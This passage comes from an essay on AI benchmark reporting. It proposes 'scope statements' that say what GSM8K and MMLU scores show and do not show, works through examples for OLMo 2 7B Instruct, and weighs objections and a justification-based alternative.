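Publishing test items risks contamination, because developers could train on them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that publication also helps developers filter the items out of their training data, and that testers can delay a release or restrict access. This only partly addresses the problem. Filtering depends on developers' goodwill, and BenchRisk gives a benchmark credit for keeping its answers secret. Publication adds little risk for MMLU and GSM8K, whose questions and answers have been public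 for years. Every test already produces the responses, so releasing them takes only the modest extra work of converting, checking and storing them.

### Two worked scope statements

Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues' card for OLMo 2 7B Instruct gives two headline numbers, 85.1% on GSM8K and 61.3% on MMLU. A scope statement for the first might read:

> The model scored 85.1% on GSM8K, a set of English word problems that need two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. OpenAI published the problems in 2021, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. The prompt included eight solved examples, the model wrote out its reasoning, and the scoring covered only the final answer. The score is good evidence that the model would solve roughly 83% to 87% of similar problems under these conditions. On its own, it isn't evidence of skill in harder maths, clear explanations, good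 tutoring or safety. About 1.7% of the problems may be wrong or ambiguous. All the problems are public, and a model that has trained on them may do worse on new ones.

The company with the homework app might have taken 85.1% to mean that the model explains homework correctly about 85% of the time. The statement corrects this, because a muddled explanation counts as a success if it ends with the right number. The test prompts also included eight solved examples, which children won't put in their messages. Still, the model gets about three in twenty of these fairly easy problems wrong, and the company might reasonably reject it for that without a trial. A score can therefore be enough to make a decision even when it is read narrowly, particularly if it is poor.

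For the second number, the statement might be:

> The model scored 61.3% on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 English exam questions in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Students collected the questions from free online sources, and 11% of them are on professional law. The model wrote out its reasoning and saw no solved examples. The score is good evidence of how often the model answers such questions correctly, averaged over this mix of subjects. The score alone isn't evidence of ability in any one subject, accuracy without answer options, professional competence or safety. An estimated 6.5% of the questions contain errors. All the questions are public, and a model that has trained on them may do worse on new ones.

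If this model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 61.3% means it knows about 48% of the answers, not the 61% many readers would assume. This correction is rough because a model can often rule out one or two options. Because the statement describes the prompt, readers can also see that 61.3% isn't directly comparable with another model's score from a prompt with five examples.

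The sentence about errors matters less here than it would for a model near the top of the scale, because at 61.3% most of the lost marks must be the model's own mistakes. The benchmark's creators could write most of a statement like this once, but whoever ran the test has to add the conditions and say which defects matter at that score.

Both statements need the words "on its own", because an overcautious scope statement can also mislead people. Benchmarks usually rank models in the same order when the differences between them are large, so it would be wrong to say that a GSM8K score reveals nothing about wider ability. A buyer choosing between a model that scores 85% and one that scores 25% can reasonably expect the first to be better at most other things too.

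### Objections

Benchmark authors can't foresee every use of their test, but they don't need to if they describe it accurately. When OpenAI released GSM8K in 2021, it couldn't have warned about a particular homework app in 2026. A statement such as "The scoring covers only the final answer" is useful to the homework company, to a bank and to anyone who later finds another use for the test. Lists of forbidden uses are the weaker part of most templates, because readers may assume that any use not listed is fine.

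A good test may also prove valid for a new purpose. GPQA was written for research on supervising AI, but it turned out to be useful for comparing models' scientific knowledge. A permanent warning against other uses would have discouraged people from finding that out. The remedy is to write "no evidence yet" instead of "invalid", date the statement and revise it. However, revision requires continued work, and Sokol and colleagues admit that their public collection of cards depends on volunteers who may lose interest. The *Evaluation Cards* platform has a field for whether a benchmark is still maintained or has a successor, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

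The most serious practical problem is that developers gain from vagueness. "Outperforms human experts" is better advertising than "matches an estimate of expert accuracy on multiple-choice questions". Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's usefulness depends on its creator's integrity and doubted that standards could soon prevent misleading cards. Reuel, Chim and colleagues compared 180 cases in which both a developer and an outsider had reported a model's result on the same benchmark. Outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer, and developers supplied none. A developer that omits these settings seems unlikely to volunteer what its score doesn't show, although the settings are not themselves statements of scope.

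Outsiders could write the statements instead, perhaps with help from language models. Sokol and colleagues had GPT-4o mini draft 100 cards from benchmark papers. Of the 25 benchmark authors who replied, 10 said that their card was correct or needed only minor clarification, so the other drafts presumably needed more work. A newer model would probably do better, but it could still miss limits that the benchmark's authors never wrote down. Raman and colleagues suggest that conferences require a card with every new benchmark. That would put pressure on researchers, but not on companies that publish scores in their own announcements.

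Even an honest statement helps only if people read it. Google explained its unusual MMLU prompting in a technical report and a footnote, but several journalists still made the claim broader. One user interviewed by Sokol and colleagues praised their card for being brief, and said that the overview and a description of the data "would be enough for me to decide". A reader like this would not get as far as the limitations. Keeping the text short and putting it beside the score, as in the two examples above, would help, but it would leave less room for details that only some readers need.

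Finally, a scope statement doesn't supply missing evidence. A hospital that reads "not evidence of how well patients will do with this model" still doesn't know how well they will do. This limits what the proposal can achieve, but it isn't a reason to leave the statement out. A scope statement couldn't have predicted how badly people did with the models in the Oxford trial, but a hospital could have learned from it not to base its plans on the 95% the models scored on their own.

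### Do cards change what readers conclude?

None of the papers behind these templates measures whether a card changes how people interpret a score. Sokol and colleagues say their user studies "confirm" that BenchmarkCards improve clarity. The evidence is interviews with ten people, six of them PhD students, who gave their opinions of a sample card, plus the authors' replies. The interviewees liked the card, and more than half usefully suggested adding example questions. But nobody compared their understanding with that of people who hadn't seen a card.

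Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues say their format's usefulness still needs empirical validation, and Raman and colleagues call their cards "proposed but not validated". Reuel, Chim and colleagues plan a systematic usability study, but the only evidence they report so far is positive comments from interviews.

Raman and colleagues describe model cards as widely adopted, and AI companies routinely publish documents under that name. But a developer can publish a model card without saying anything about the scope of its benchmark scores, so the popularity of model cards is weak evidence that scope statements would spread.

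Researchers could easily test the effect of a scope statement by adding a third group to the experiment with hospital managers described earlier. This group would see the exam score together with the statement. The researchers should check whether the group's guesses are closer to the real result, not just lower. A warning that makes people distrust every score equally would be no improvement, especially for professionals, who in interviews were already sceptical of benchmarks.

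### Making the person who cites the score justify it

Another option is to make whoever uses a score for a new purpose responsible for justifying that use. This follows Kane's view that validity is a property of an interpretation of a score, not of the test. The second half of Raman and colleagues' healthcare template takes this approach.

The homework company would have to compare each feature of GSM8K with how children will use its product. Adults wrote GSM8K's problems, and each problem is complete, whereas the company will receive messages from children, who may send only half a problem. A child may also ask "why?" three times, while the test involves a single answer. The scoring checks only a number, so it doesn't measure the quality of the explanations the company sells. Because the company knows its customers, it can find these gaps much more reliably than the GSM8K paper could have.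 It would then have to fill them with its own evidence, such as a trial with children.

A written justification also makes it easier to assign responsibility. If a hospital states that its patients' messages will be as complete as the test questions, and never checks, everyone can see later who made the mistake. Raman and colleagues make a similar point when they answer the objection that their cards are a burden with little benefit for regulators. They also disagree that practitioners already know what the cards would tell them. A doctor may realise that patients' messages differ from exam questions, but not know whether this matters more than the switch from one message to a conversation. In their analysis of the Oxford trial, the switch to a conversation mattered more.

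This approach has its own weaknesses. A company that wants to launch a product has as much reason to be generous in its justification as a developer has to be vague. Thousands of users would repeat work that a benchmark's authors could do once. Most people who misread a score never cite it formally, so they would never write a justification. For example, a parent might see "90% on MMLU" in an advertisement and conclude that the chatbot can be trusted with a child's fever.

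The two approaches work better together because they require different knowledge. The homework company couldn't have made its list without facts that only the authors and testers had about how they chose the questions and ran the test. But only the company knows what it wants to do with the result. The amount of justification required should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A researcher who uses GSM8K to choose among three small models for an experiment needs to write a sentence at most, but a hospital that cites an exam score as a reason to let a model advise patients should have to produce evidence from patients.
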